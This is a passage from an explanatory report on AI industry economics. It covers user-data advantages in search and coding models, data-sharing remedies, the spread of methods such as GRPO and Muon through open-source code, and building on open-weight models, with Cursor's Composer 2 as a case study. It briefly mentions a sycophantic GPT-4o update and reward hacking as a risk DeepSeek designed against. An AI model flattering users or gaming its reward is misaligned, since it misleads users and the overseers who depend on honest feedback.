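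Their 2019 draft, *Data Network Effects*, describes logs of about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in the summer of 2010. The researchers counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. Results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster, making the curve above steeper, when Yahoo had longer histories for those people. A company with many users and long records of each may therefore have a larger advantage than its number of searches suggests.

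This study was observational, so keywords that attract long-standing users could differ in other ways. By contrast, Chiou and Tucker (2017), as summarised by Schaefer and Sapi, studied a change in data-retention policy and found no sign that keeping users' data for less time made search results worse. Schaefer and Sapi respond that their own measure of quality is more detailed.

Scale appears to help less in sales forecasting. Bajari and colleagues (2019) examined the system Amazon uses to predict sales. According to Schaefer and Sapi's summary, Amazon's forecasts improved as it observed a product for longer, with diminishing returns, but observing more products in the same category had no noticeable effect.

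Transfer of learning between tasks matters even more for language models, because one set of weights handles every task. If users' corrections to Python code also improve a model's Rust, a company with many Python users has an advantage in both languages. If they don't, a small company that serves Rust programmers could be ahead in its own field. Amazon's forecasts can't settle this, because predicting the sales of two products is quite unlike writing code in two languages.

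A follower can also get some of the benefit of the leader's user data by renting access to its cloud service. In *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) worked with a technology company whose search product used the autocomplete API of a leading search engine. They randomised access to the API among more than two million users for 108 days. Klein and colleagues report that removing it reduced the rate at which people clicked on search suggestions by 4.6%. This modest loss includes the value of the leader's algorithm as well as its data.

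### Sharing search data with rivals

If rare queries are the main obstacle for small search engines, governments could make Google share the data it has collected from its users. Google could still use the data after sharing it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act gives other search engines the right to request query data from the largest firms, and Klein and colleagues argue that their results support this rule. They expect rivals with better data to have more reason to innovate, which would pressure Google to do the same.

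A US federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, particularly through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on Apple's and other companies' devices. In 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals. Google's default deals and its advantage in data need different remedies. If people use Google because it comes with their phone, better results from Bing won't make many of them switch.

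In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes using a field experiment and Microsoft's search logs. They estimated that correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing obstacles to choice would raise Bing's market share by 15 percentage points. Sharing Google's click-and-query data with Microsoft might have little effect on market shares. Their January 2026 revision reports that requiring people to choose a search engine barely helped Bing. Paying Google users to try Bing worked better, because they came to think more highly of it and many wanted to keep using it.

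This conflicts with the Cliqz experiment less than it may seem. Klein and colleagues measured the quality of results, while Allcott and colleagues estimated how many people would switch. Microsoft also already had far more data than Cliqz, so additional data would probably have improved its results less. Sharing data may help a tiny search engine produce decent results and still leave Google with most of the market.

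Hagiu and Wright add that an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to attract customers with low prices now. The incumbent then faces less competition and can charge more until the data arrives. In their model, sharing data leaves consumers worse off overall only if the entrant's product is good enough for it to offer large discounts but not good enough to win without the data. Otherwise, sharing helps consumers or makes no difference to them. Because the argument depends on prices, it applies better to AI subscriptions than to free web search.

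### What carries over to language models

People's behaviour shows what they wanted less clearly when they use a language model than when they use a search engine. Hagiu counts Google Search and Spotify among the rare products where ordinary use gives a clear signal and the company can learn from it automatically. Chatbot makers have had to design ways to get feedback, such as asking users to choose between two answers. Cursor's Tab comes closest to search, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. A long conversation with ChatGPT may contain no clear sign of whether the user got what they wanted, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that a company can badly misread the feedback it does get.

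Some useful feedback doesn't require many users. Cursor, for example, found that people kept a new model's edits 2.28% more often than the old model's. If they kept 80% of the old model's edits, a test with roughly 7,500 edits from each model would usually detect that difference. In practice the test would need more edits, because edits by the same programmer tend to resemble each other, but a small company could still collect enough. Training on live feedback takes much more data.

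Hagiu and Wright point out that data must also stay useful to protect a leader for long. Cursor's live training needs fresh logs, so its advantage comes from having users today. A rival that attracted programmers with a better product would soon have its own logs, and Cursor's old ones would give it little protection.

Companies can often use something else in place of user data, as happened in speech recognition. Early dictation software had to learn each customer's voice, so it improved with use and customers had a reason to stay. Developers then trained systems on large existing databases of speech, which let them understand new speakers with little or no extra training, and many companies could offer the service. Hagiu argues that the same applies to AI in general, because companies can buy data more easily than they can attract users, and public datasets and open-source models make it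 hard to build an unassailable position, except for the rare company with truly unique data.

The coding models in the previous section support his view. Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated sessions, and GitHub used recordings of its staff and grades from another model. A company needs money and skilled people for this, but it doesn't need many customers. Knowing what customers struggle with still helps it choose the right tasks.

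Other companies may also be able to copy an improvement without the data behind it. *Is knowledge power?* observes that when a company learns from its users which features they like, a rival can see those features and build them too. Improvements within a complicated process are harder to copy. A model falls in between, because its weights are hidden but anyone with access can study its answers.

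The best reply to these arguments is that some data doesn't exist until somebody deploys a product. Dennis Mortensen founded x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI), which made an AI agent that arranged meetings by email. In a 2015 interview that Hagiu and Wright quote, he dismissed the idea that Google's email and calendar records would give it an advantage. "They actually have no data set, as in zero", he said. Google had plenty of emails between people, but none that showed how a person would respond to his agent, and the only way to find out was to have the agent email people and see how they replied.

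Modern agents have the same problem over longer periods. A simulated computer can show whether a program passes its tests, but it can't easily show that the customer changed their mind halfway through or that a colleague refused to maintain the finished code. If this feedback matters most, companies without users will struggle to replace it.

Longer tasks also produce fewer user judgments. A programmer might judge an agent's work eight times in a working day by checking it every hour, but only once if the agent runs until evening. A small company could then have too few judgments, which would favour companies with many users. People might make up the difference by running several agents at once, and better simulated users would also reduce the larger companies' advantage.

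To settle the matter, a company would have to do for a language model what Cliqz did for search. It could train copies of one model on 1%, 10% and all of its user feedback, keep everything else the same, and test them on common and rare tasks. The published results from Cursor and GitHub compare finished models that differ in several ways, so readers can't tell from them how much of the gain a company with a tenth of the users would have achieved. As Klein and colleagues note, usage data is usually proprietary, so academics and public authorities can't check such effects themselves. A company's user count is often public, but outsiders can't see how many conversations remain after opt-outs and filtering, how many of those contain usable feedback, or whether the model would still learn anything from another million.

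## How open-source code carries methods between developers

User data usually stays with the company that collects it, but methods for training on it spread easily. The formula behind Cursor's Tab model goes back to a 1992 paper, and anyone can download software that applies it. Published code saves developers from rebuilding a method from its description, but it doesn't give them everything they need to get the same results.

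### Layers of shared code

A newcomer who wants to train and run a language model can get most of the necessary software for free.

| Layer | Examples | What it saves a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Working out by hand how each weight affects the error, and writing low-level code for the chips |
| Training library | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | Splitting one model across many chips and keeping them in step |
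| Serving software | vLLM | Managing memory and grouping many users' requests so that the chips stay busy |
| Reference implementation | nanoGPT, Open-R1 | Guessing the details that a paper leaves out |

Large models are hard to train without a training library. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the largest version of Nvidia's A100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so engineers have to divide the model between chips to train it. OpenAI didn't publish the software it used for this. Other developers used code from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, first released in September 2019, to help train Meta's OPT-175B, BLOOM and several other large models.

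A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could do the same with Megatron-LM and enough money. People who used open-source tools like this on larger models found them less convenient. Sid Black, who worked on a 20-billion-parameter model at the volunteer research group EleutherAI, said Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and slow to extend, but he was still glad to have them.

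### GRPO, from paper to common tool

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). GRPO is a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was already widely used, that needs less compute.

PPO trains a second model, called a value model, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The main model then learns from the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. But the value model is usually about as large as the main one, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO gets rid of it. The main model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and the training code compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

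$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *Â<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of each token and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

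Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If two answers are right, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model has nothing to learn from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) explains that DAPO, a variant from ByteDance, leaves such groups out of training.

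Even this short formula leaves the programmer a choice, because there are two ways to calculate a standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four in the first example would change the advantages to 1.5 and −0.5. This difference may not matter much, but a large training system involves many such choices, and working code shows which ones its programmers made.

DeepSeek first used GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, sampling 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. On two maths benchmarks, the trained model beat all the open models of up to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek compared it with. Eleven months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

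DeepSeek had first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to its DeepSeek-V3 base model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the team set rewards with fixed rules that checked the answer and its format, avoiding a learned reward model because of the risk of reward hacking. For R1, the team added a small set of worked examples before reinforcement learning, which made the answers readable and improved performance.

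The same month, Hugging Face added GRPO to TRL, its open-source library for post-training. A developer could then use the method by supplying a model, some questions and a function that scores answers. Other companies soon applied it to new tasks. Meta's SWE-RL, for example, rewarded a model for producing code changes similar to those programmers had made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41% of the problems in a human-checked version of SWE-bench.

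GRPO was public for almost a year before R1, so publishing a method doesn't guarantee that developers will adopt it. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. Other developers learn from a strong result which of the many published methods is worth their time.

### The reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's training pipeline "technically transparent" and the standard reference for this kind of training. However, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek withheld the training data and many of the settings for each stage. Other developers could use what DeepSeek had published to attempt the same kind of training, but they couldn't repeat its work exactly.

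The original training of R1-Zero and R1 cost far less than building their base model, DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or just under $300,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts the cost of the base model at about $5.6 million. Neither figure covers salaries, and the $300,000 figure also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

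Most public projects were much smaller in scale. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter model, and its developers advertised a cost of less than $30. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, cost about $4,500 to train, according to its developers. Zhang and colleagues list fifteen reinforcement-learning projects besides DeepSeek's own. The largest of these trained 32-billion-parameter models, while R1 has about 660 billion parameters. These projects show that the method works on small models, but none rebuilt R1.

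GRPO wasn't essential. Of the fifteen, five used it as published, three used the older PPO, and seven used alternatives, including modified versions of GRPO. Rewards that a computer can check and a capable base model probably mattered more than the exact formula.

Other groups tried to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek had made these by fine-tuning Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on 800,000 examples that it kept private, so the outside groups collected their own questions and had R1 write the answers. The table gives scores that Zhang and colleagues collected on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition.

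| Project | Training examples | Score at 7 billion parameters | Score at 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 55.5% | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | – | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | – | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 31.3% | 68.0% |
| Open-R1 | Up to 220,000 | 36.7% | – |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | – | 56.7% |

Two of the projects matched DeepSeek with the larger model, but Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce the whole pipeline in public, was almost 19 points behind with the smaller one. The projects started from different versions of Qwen, so their data wasn't the only difference. The exam also has just 30 questions, so a half-point gap is meaningless. Reinforcement learning without R1's answers did somewhat better than Open-R1. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions a 7-billion-parameter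 model that reached 43.3%, then the best open result of its kind.

Test questions in the training data may have inflated some of the projects' other scores. Zhang and colleagues found only two reports on these fine-tuning datasets that described removing such questions, and Light-R1's developers found questions from MATH500, another popular benchmark, in several of the datasets. The projects also concentrated on maths and code, whereas a quarter of DeepSeek's examples covered writing, role-play and other general tasks.

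Still, the projects supplied much of what DeepSeek had left out. Zhang and colleagues could list common learning rates, batch sizes and methods for filtering questions because dozens of researchers had published theirs. By May 2025, developers starting out had a much better guide than was available in January.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In early 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code that could train the smallest version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The programmer Keller Jordan turned the code into a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors train a small language model until its loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. Anyone who beats the record publishes their code, and the next competitor can start from that code.

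METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds in a social-media post, which would be a 35-fold speedup overall.

METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas that competitors took directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3 times as fast, and new inventions another 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the total speedup. Many of the changes were simple. One competitor gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released part of PyTorch. Others upgraded PyTorch or adjusted a single setting.

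Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun invented more methods as they ran out of existing ones to import. Only one of the first 20 records used a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The record time stalled at about 3 minutes for half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the changes behind that drop had not appeared anywhere outside the competition's code, so someone who read only research papers would have missed them.

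The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer that Jordan introduced in the third record. It repeats a short calculation several times to even out each update to the weights, so that a few strong directions don't dominate. METR notes that developers later used Muon in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Muon came from a competition with a 124-million-parameter model, and DeepSeek used it to train one with 1.6 trillion parameters. Three of the optimizer coefficients in DeepSeek's V4 paper are the ones in Jordan's original code.

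It's unclear how many of the other gains hold at that scale. METR expects methods whose benefits grow with model size to transfer, and tricks that suit only small models to fail. Some improvements have carried over to slightly larger models. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), put many of them into nanochat, a separate project, and trained a model that beat the full-sized GPT-2 for about $73. He estimated that OpenAI's original training run cost $43,000 in 2019, though newer chips account for part of the difference. A reader of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the speedrun to a hobbyist finding better ways to grow common bacteria, and doubted that it would help well-funded companies. Most individual records probably won't help them, but Muon is a large exception.

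*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the number of calculations needed for training fell roughly in line with training time, so the gains come mainly from doing fewer calculations rather than running the chips harder. Developers with different hardware may benefit little from code written for one chip, but they can use a method that needs fewer calculations. The estimates are rough because AI models worked them out from the code.

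AI agents have also joined the competition. By April 2026, four records credited an agent together with a person, and one of the agents found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. The company Prime Intellect later ran agents on a version of the contest that tests only optimizers. The agents beat the human record, mostly by combining methods and tuning settings, but they struggled to invent anything and needed newly published human records to keep improving.

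Tests of AI agents also show how much easier it is to copy code than to follow a description. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next, sometimes with written hints. They often failed even when the hints were detailed, whereas a competitor with the next record's code could have copied it. Newer agents would presumably fail less often.

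### Why GPT-3 took two years to copy

Free training code did less to spread GPT-3. Rethink Priorities studied nine models, including GPT-3, to learn how the capability spread and what slowed it. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but delayed publishing it by about nine months. Meta released the first successful replication, an equally good open model called OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3.

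Cottier, who led the study, thinks compute was the main obstacle. Compute for a typical project of this kind cost about 16 times as much as salaries (with a 90% range of 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute, including experiments and failed attempts, and Meta spent $6 million. Better chips explain part of the drop. Published methods and tools also helped, and Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

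The second obstacle was a shortage of engineers who had trained large models before. Money could partly replace skill. Cottier estimates that a group with $10 million for compute would have needed about four people with two years of relevant experience between them, because it could afford mistakes. With $2 million, it would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

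Access to OpenAI's training code would have helped less. Cottier's best guess is that it would have saved Meta two weeks and EleutherAI two months. EleutherAI had set out to replicate GPT-3, but even with free computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave, it only managed a model about a ninth of the size.

These are one researcher's estimates, with wide ranges, and the obstacles are hard to separate. Good code reduces the number of experienced engineers a project needs, so a shortage of engineers partly reflects a shortage of code. Salaries also understate the difficulty of hiring, since a company may be unable to hire the right people at any salary. But a saving of two weeks is small next to a delay of 23 months, so the conclusion would hold even if Cottier's guess were several times too low.

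Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped the spread most, followed by donated computing power and then open-source training tools. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but it took GPT-3 to convince them that making language models much larger would pay off. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have taken another six months (with a 90% range of one to 18) to make the same discovery. R1 drew attention to GRPO in the same way. By then, developers could also build on powerful open-weight models, so they could try GRPO without first paying for a GPT-3-sized training run.

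### Why companies give code away

Ben Braiek, Khomh and Adams (2018), in *The Open-Closed Principle of Modern Machine Learning Frameworks*, studied who builds free AI software. They chose 20 popular frameworks on GitHub, ten owned by companies and ten run by communities, and looked up the main contributors on LinkedIn and Google Scholar to find out who employed them.

Many volunteers took part, but paid staff usually wrote most of the code. One framework, spaCy, had 117 contributors, three of whom made more than 90% of the contributions. Employees of sponsoring companies also made more than half the changes in four of the ten community projects, including PyTorch and Keras. Calling PyTorch a community project was therefore generous, and the balance between companies and volunteers depends partly on how projects are classified. The researchers also used people's current jobs, so they would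 have counted volunteers as paid staff if a sponsor had later hired them.

The researchers suspected that companies used free frameworks to sell cloud computing. Google, for example, designed its TPU chips to run TensorFlow models well and rented them out through its cloud service. Users could run their code elsewhere, but it might be slower. Nvidia has a similar reason to maintain Megatron, because people who train large models with it need a lot of chips. A recent Nvidia post reports a speed record for training DeepSeek-V3 and ends by suggesting that readers get started with the library. Nvidia published the code for its original Megatron model but kept the weights. Publishing the code encouraged customers to train their own models on Nvidia's hardware, which some would not have needed to do if they had the weights.

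A company also benefits when its software becomes the standard. New employees already know how to use it, researchers elsewhere publish methods that work with it, and outsiders find bugs. Even direct competitors cooperate for these reasons. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) examines how rival companies write code together in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers library, and why companies donated 43 AI software projects to the Linux Foundation. A company that donates software gives up some control over it, but rivals are more willing to build on software that a competitor can't change at will. Osborne worked part-time for the foundation, which gave him good access but also a connection to the organisation he was studying.

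Companies also share their methods, especially in research papers, to help them recruit. Scientists often want other people to read, check and use their work, so a company that forbids publication may find it harder to hire them. This helps explain why companies published the details of GPT-3-like models even while most kept the weights private.

### What developers keep back

In 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. That has largely happened. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, design and main training settings, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing competition and safety. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published long reports on their best models' capabilities and safety testing, but very little about how they trained them.

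DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers have published much more, as the R1 and V4 papers show. Cursor took a middle course with Composer 2, describing its training methods at length but not releasing the weights. Using someone else's training method is difficult without a suitable model, but readers can apply Cursor's method to an open-weight model, as Cursor did.

Even the more open companies keep their data private, perhaps partly because listing their sources would make it easier for copyright holders to sue. Data is also harder to replace than code. Any competent programmer can write GRPO from the formula, but the outside groups that wanted DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had to build their own collections, and most of their models scored lower.

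Published code doesn't provide computing power either. An entry in Jordan's speedrun competition needs eight H100 chips for less than two minutes, which costs about a dollar in rent. Testing a new idea on a full-size trillion-parameter model might take thousands of chips for weeks. Large companies can therefore get more out of a published method than the person who invented it. The competition produced Muon, but it took companies with far more hardware to show that it worked in very large models.

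Much of what engineers learn from failure also stays private. METR points out that the speedrun's history contains only successful ideas, so nobody can tell how many attempts each one took. DeepSeek described two failed approaches in the R1 paper: a model that scored each step of the reasoning and a search through partial answers. Meta published a logbook covering about 11 weeks of work on OPT-175B. Prime Intellect released about 10,000 logs from its agents' speedrun attempts, along with the agents' notes. Sharing logs is easy when each run is small, but a company that has spent millions of dollars finding out what doesn't work may keep the results private so that its competitors have to spend as much.

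## Building on downloaded weights

A developer who wants to use a published training method such as GRPO can start from a downloaded model. An API gives them less freedom. Some providers fine-tune hosted models for customers, but they keep the new weights on their own servers. With a downloaded copy, a hospital can run a model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, even if the company that made it has stopped offering it. Developers can also compress the weights, retrain them or add new parts, and many licences let them publish the result.

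### Compression

A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for many laptops. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits, the same model takes up 3.5 gigabytes.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round. In a simple version, it divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a step size for each block and records each weight as the nearest whole number of steps. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.07 and −0.55, and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. The step is 0.82 ÷ 7, or about 0.117, and the weights become 7, −3, 1 and −5. When the model runs, the software multiplies these numbers by the step and gets 0.82, −0.35, 0.12 and −0.59. Three of the four are slightly wrong, but the model adds up thousands of products in each calculation, and many of the errors cancel.

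Smaller blocks make the rounding more accurate, because one unusually large weight affects the step size of fewer neighbours. But each block's step size also takes up space. Cursor trained Composer 2 with a variant of Nvidia's NVFP4 format, which stores an eight-bit scale for every 16 four-bit values, or about 4.5 bits per value. At such low precision, a faster but less exact method of division made training break down after roughly a hundred steps, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

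Most people download a model that somebody else has compressed. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025. Among models less than a year old, three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of downloads. One of them, the LM Studio community, prepares models for a program that runs them on personal computers. The community had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team combined.

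### Low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning takes several times as much memory as running a model, because the training software stores extra numbers for every weight it changes. The common optimizer Adam, for example, keeps two running averages for each weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this extra memory use by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged.

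Suppose one layer of a model multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The developer chooses *r*, the rank. *A* reduces the 4,096 input numbers to *r* numbers, and *B* turns those back into 4,096, which the layer adds to its usual output. Training normally starts with *B* at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

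*W* contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. At two bytes per number, *B* and *A* take up about 260 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for *W*.

After training, the developer can either add *BA* to *W* once and run the model at its original speed, or keep the small matrices in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it when needed. With different adapters, one copy of a base model can serve both a law firm and a games studio. Longpre and colleagues describe how volunteers used LoRA and other methods to build libraries of artistic styles for the image generator Stable Diffusion after its release in 2022.

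*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) says that LoRA generally performs about as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA probably suits a change of style or format better than a large body of new knowledge, because a rank-16 adapter can change each matrix in only 16 independent directions. Cursor, which could afford full fine-tuning, updated every weight in Composer 2. LoRA still requires holding *W* in memory, so fine-tuning a very large model takes a lot of hardware even with LoRA.

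### The cost of running a large model

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights. The table shows how many 80-gigabyte chips it takes just to hold them.

| Precision | Memory for the weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,080 gigabytes | 26 |
| 8 bits | 1,040 gigabytes | 13 |
| 4 bits, plus scales | 585 gigabytes | 8 |

Newer chips have more memory, but the operator also needs memory for every conversation in progress. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 32 billion of its weights, about 3%, for each token. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may use different weights.

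At $2 per chip-hour, the rate assumed for DeepSeek's R1, eight chips cost $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year. The price is the same whether they process one request an hour or thousands. A cloud host can combine requests from many customers and keep the chips busy, so most customers pay far less than they would for their own machines.

Any company with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model without having to recover the cost of training it. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers, but only two for GPT-5 (OpenAI and its partner Microsoft). Customers get less privacy from a host than from running the model themselves, but they can switch hosts without changing models and bring the model in-house later if they grow large enough.

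Most downloads are of much smaller models. Longpre and colleagues report that the average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few very large models, which relatively few people have the hardware to run, pull up the average. A median-sized model takes up less than a gigabyte at 16 bits per parameter.

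### How Cursor built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2 after comparing candidates on their knowledge of code, their ability to track a program's state and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor also considered how efficiently each would run.

The engineers first continued Kimi's pre-training on data that was mostly code. They used passages of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then lengthened them to 256,000 so that the model could work with more code at once. They finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

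To check that the extra pre-training was worthwhile, Cursor tested it on a smaller open-weight model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Cursor gave the model three different amounts of extra pre-training, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. Without open weights, Cursor would have had to train its own small model for this test.

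Cursor also added layers to Kimi that predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions together, which takes less time than producing the tokens one by one. An API customer couldn't make this kind of change to someone else's model.

Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Even for this, it used a host, Fireworks AI, to run the copies of the model that attempted the tasks. The copies ran in the United States and Europe and needed new weights after every training step. Sending a trillion weights each time would have been slow, so Cursor sent only the changes, compressed to a few gigabytes.

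The finished model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2% and GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. A company could therefore get close to the leading models of early 2026 in one field without training its own base model. However, Cursor designed the benchmark and trained Composer with the same tools it used for the test.

The gains over Kimi were less consistent on public benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, compared with 47.3% for Kimi in Cursor's tests and 50.8% in Moonshot's. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi scored 65.1% when Cursor tested it and 73.0% when Moonshot did, so the gain is only 0.7 percentage points if Moonshot's figure is right. Cursor's training helped most on the kind of work its customers do.

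Cursor also trains Composer on its users' reactions, although the technical report on Composer 2 covers only prepared tasks. Composer therefore combines a base model that anyone can download with feedback that only Cursor can collect. Moonshot, which paid to train the base model, can use some of the low-level chip code that Cursor published but can't download Composer.

### Who downloads open-weight models

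Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads, but estimates of their share range from 17% to 56%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 prominent language models, gives one of the highest estimates. Hugging Face (2026) and a table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* give figures between those extremes.

| Source | Period | What it counts | China | United States |
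|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | New models of all kinds, with one download per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | Downloads from its site | 41% | Not given |
| The Decoder | 2025 | Downloads in a model's first year, by the model's origin | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Prominent language models, with repeated downloads | 56% | 35% |

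Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers treat repackaged models. If someone downloads a compressed version of Qwen from the LM Studio community, Longpre and colleagues leave the download out of China's 17.1%, because an international online group uploaded the file. Such groups and individuals without a listed country made up 57.6% of their count, but only 21.1% of The Decoder's. The Decoder's table therefore probably lists many repackaged models under the original developer's country. That is more useful for measuring whose models people build on.

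The ranking of companies also depends on the method. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026, twice as many as for Meta's Llama and several times as many as for DeepSeek. In Longpre and colleagues' data, DeepSeek had 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6%. The two studies cover different periods and treat repeated downloads differently. Repeated downloads are especially common for small models, and Qwen has many of these, while DeepSeek is strongest among the largest models.

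Many repeated downloads come from automatic software tests. Each time programmers change some code, a test may download a small model to check that everything still works. Longpre and colleagues cite the popular serving software vLLM, which automatically downloads Meta's tiny OPT-125M even though hardly anyone uses it. They reduce the problem by counting each user once a day and ignoring models more than a year old. This makes the count more realistic, but it also leaves out companies that still rely on older models.

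Lambert and Brand offer a different correction, dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. After 180 days, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as this benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below it. The comparison is fairer to large models, but it doesn't separate downloads by people from those by automatic tests.

Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once, copy it to a thousand machines and serve millions of customers. When Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, it may have added only a few downloads to Moonshot's total.

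### What people use and pay for

OpenRouter's records measure use more directly because they count the tokens that models process. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models handled about 21% of its tokens from May to September 2025 but earned only 4% of the revenue, because the average price per token for open models was about 16% of that for closed ones. In one week of September, the leading closed models brought in $4.2 million and the leading open ones $142,000.

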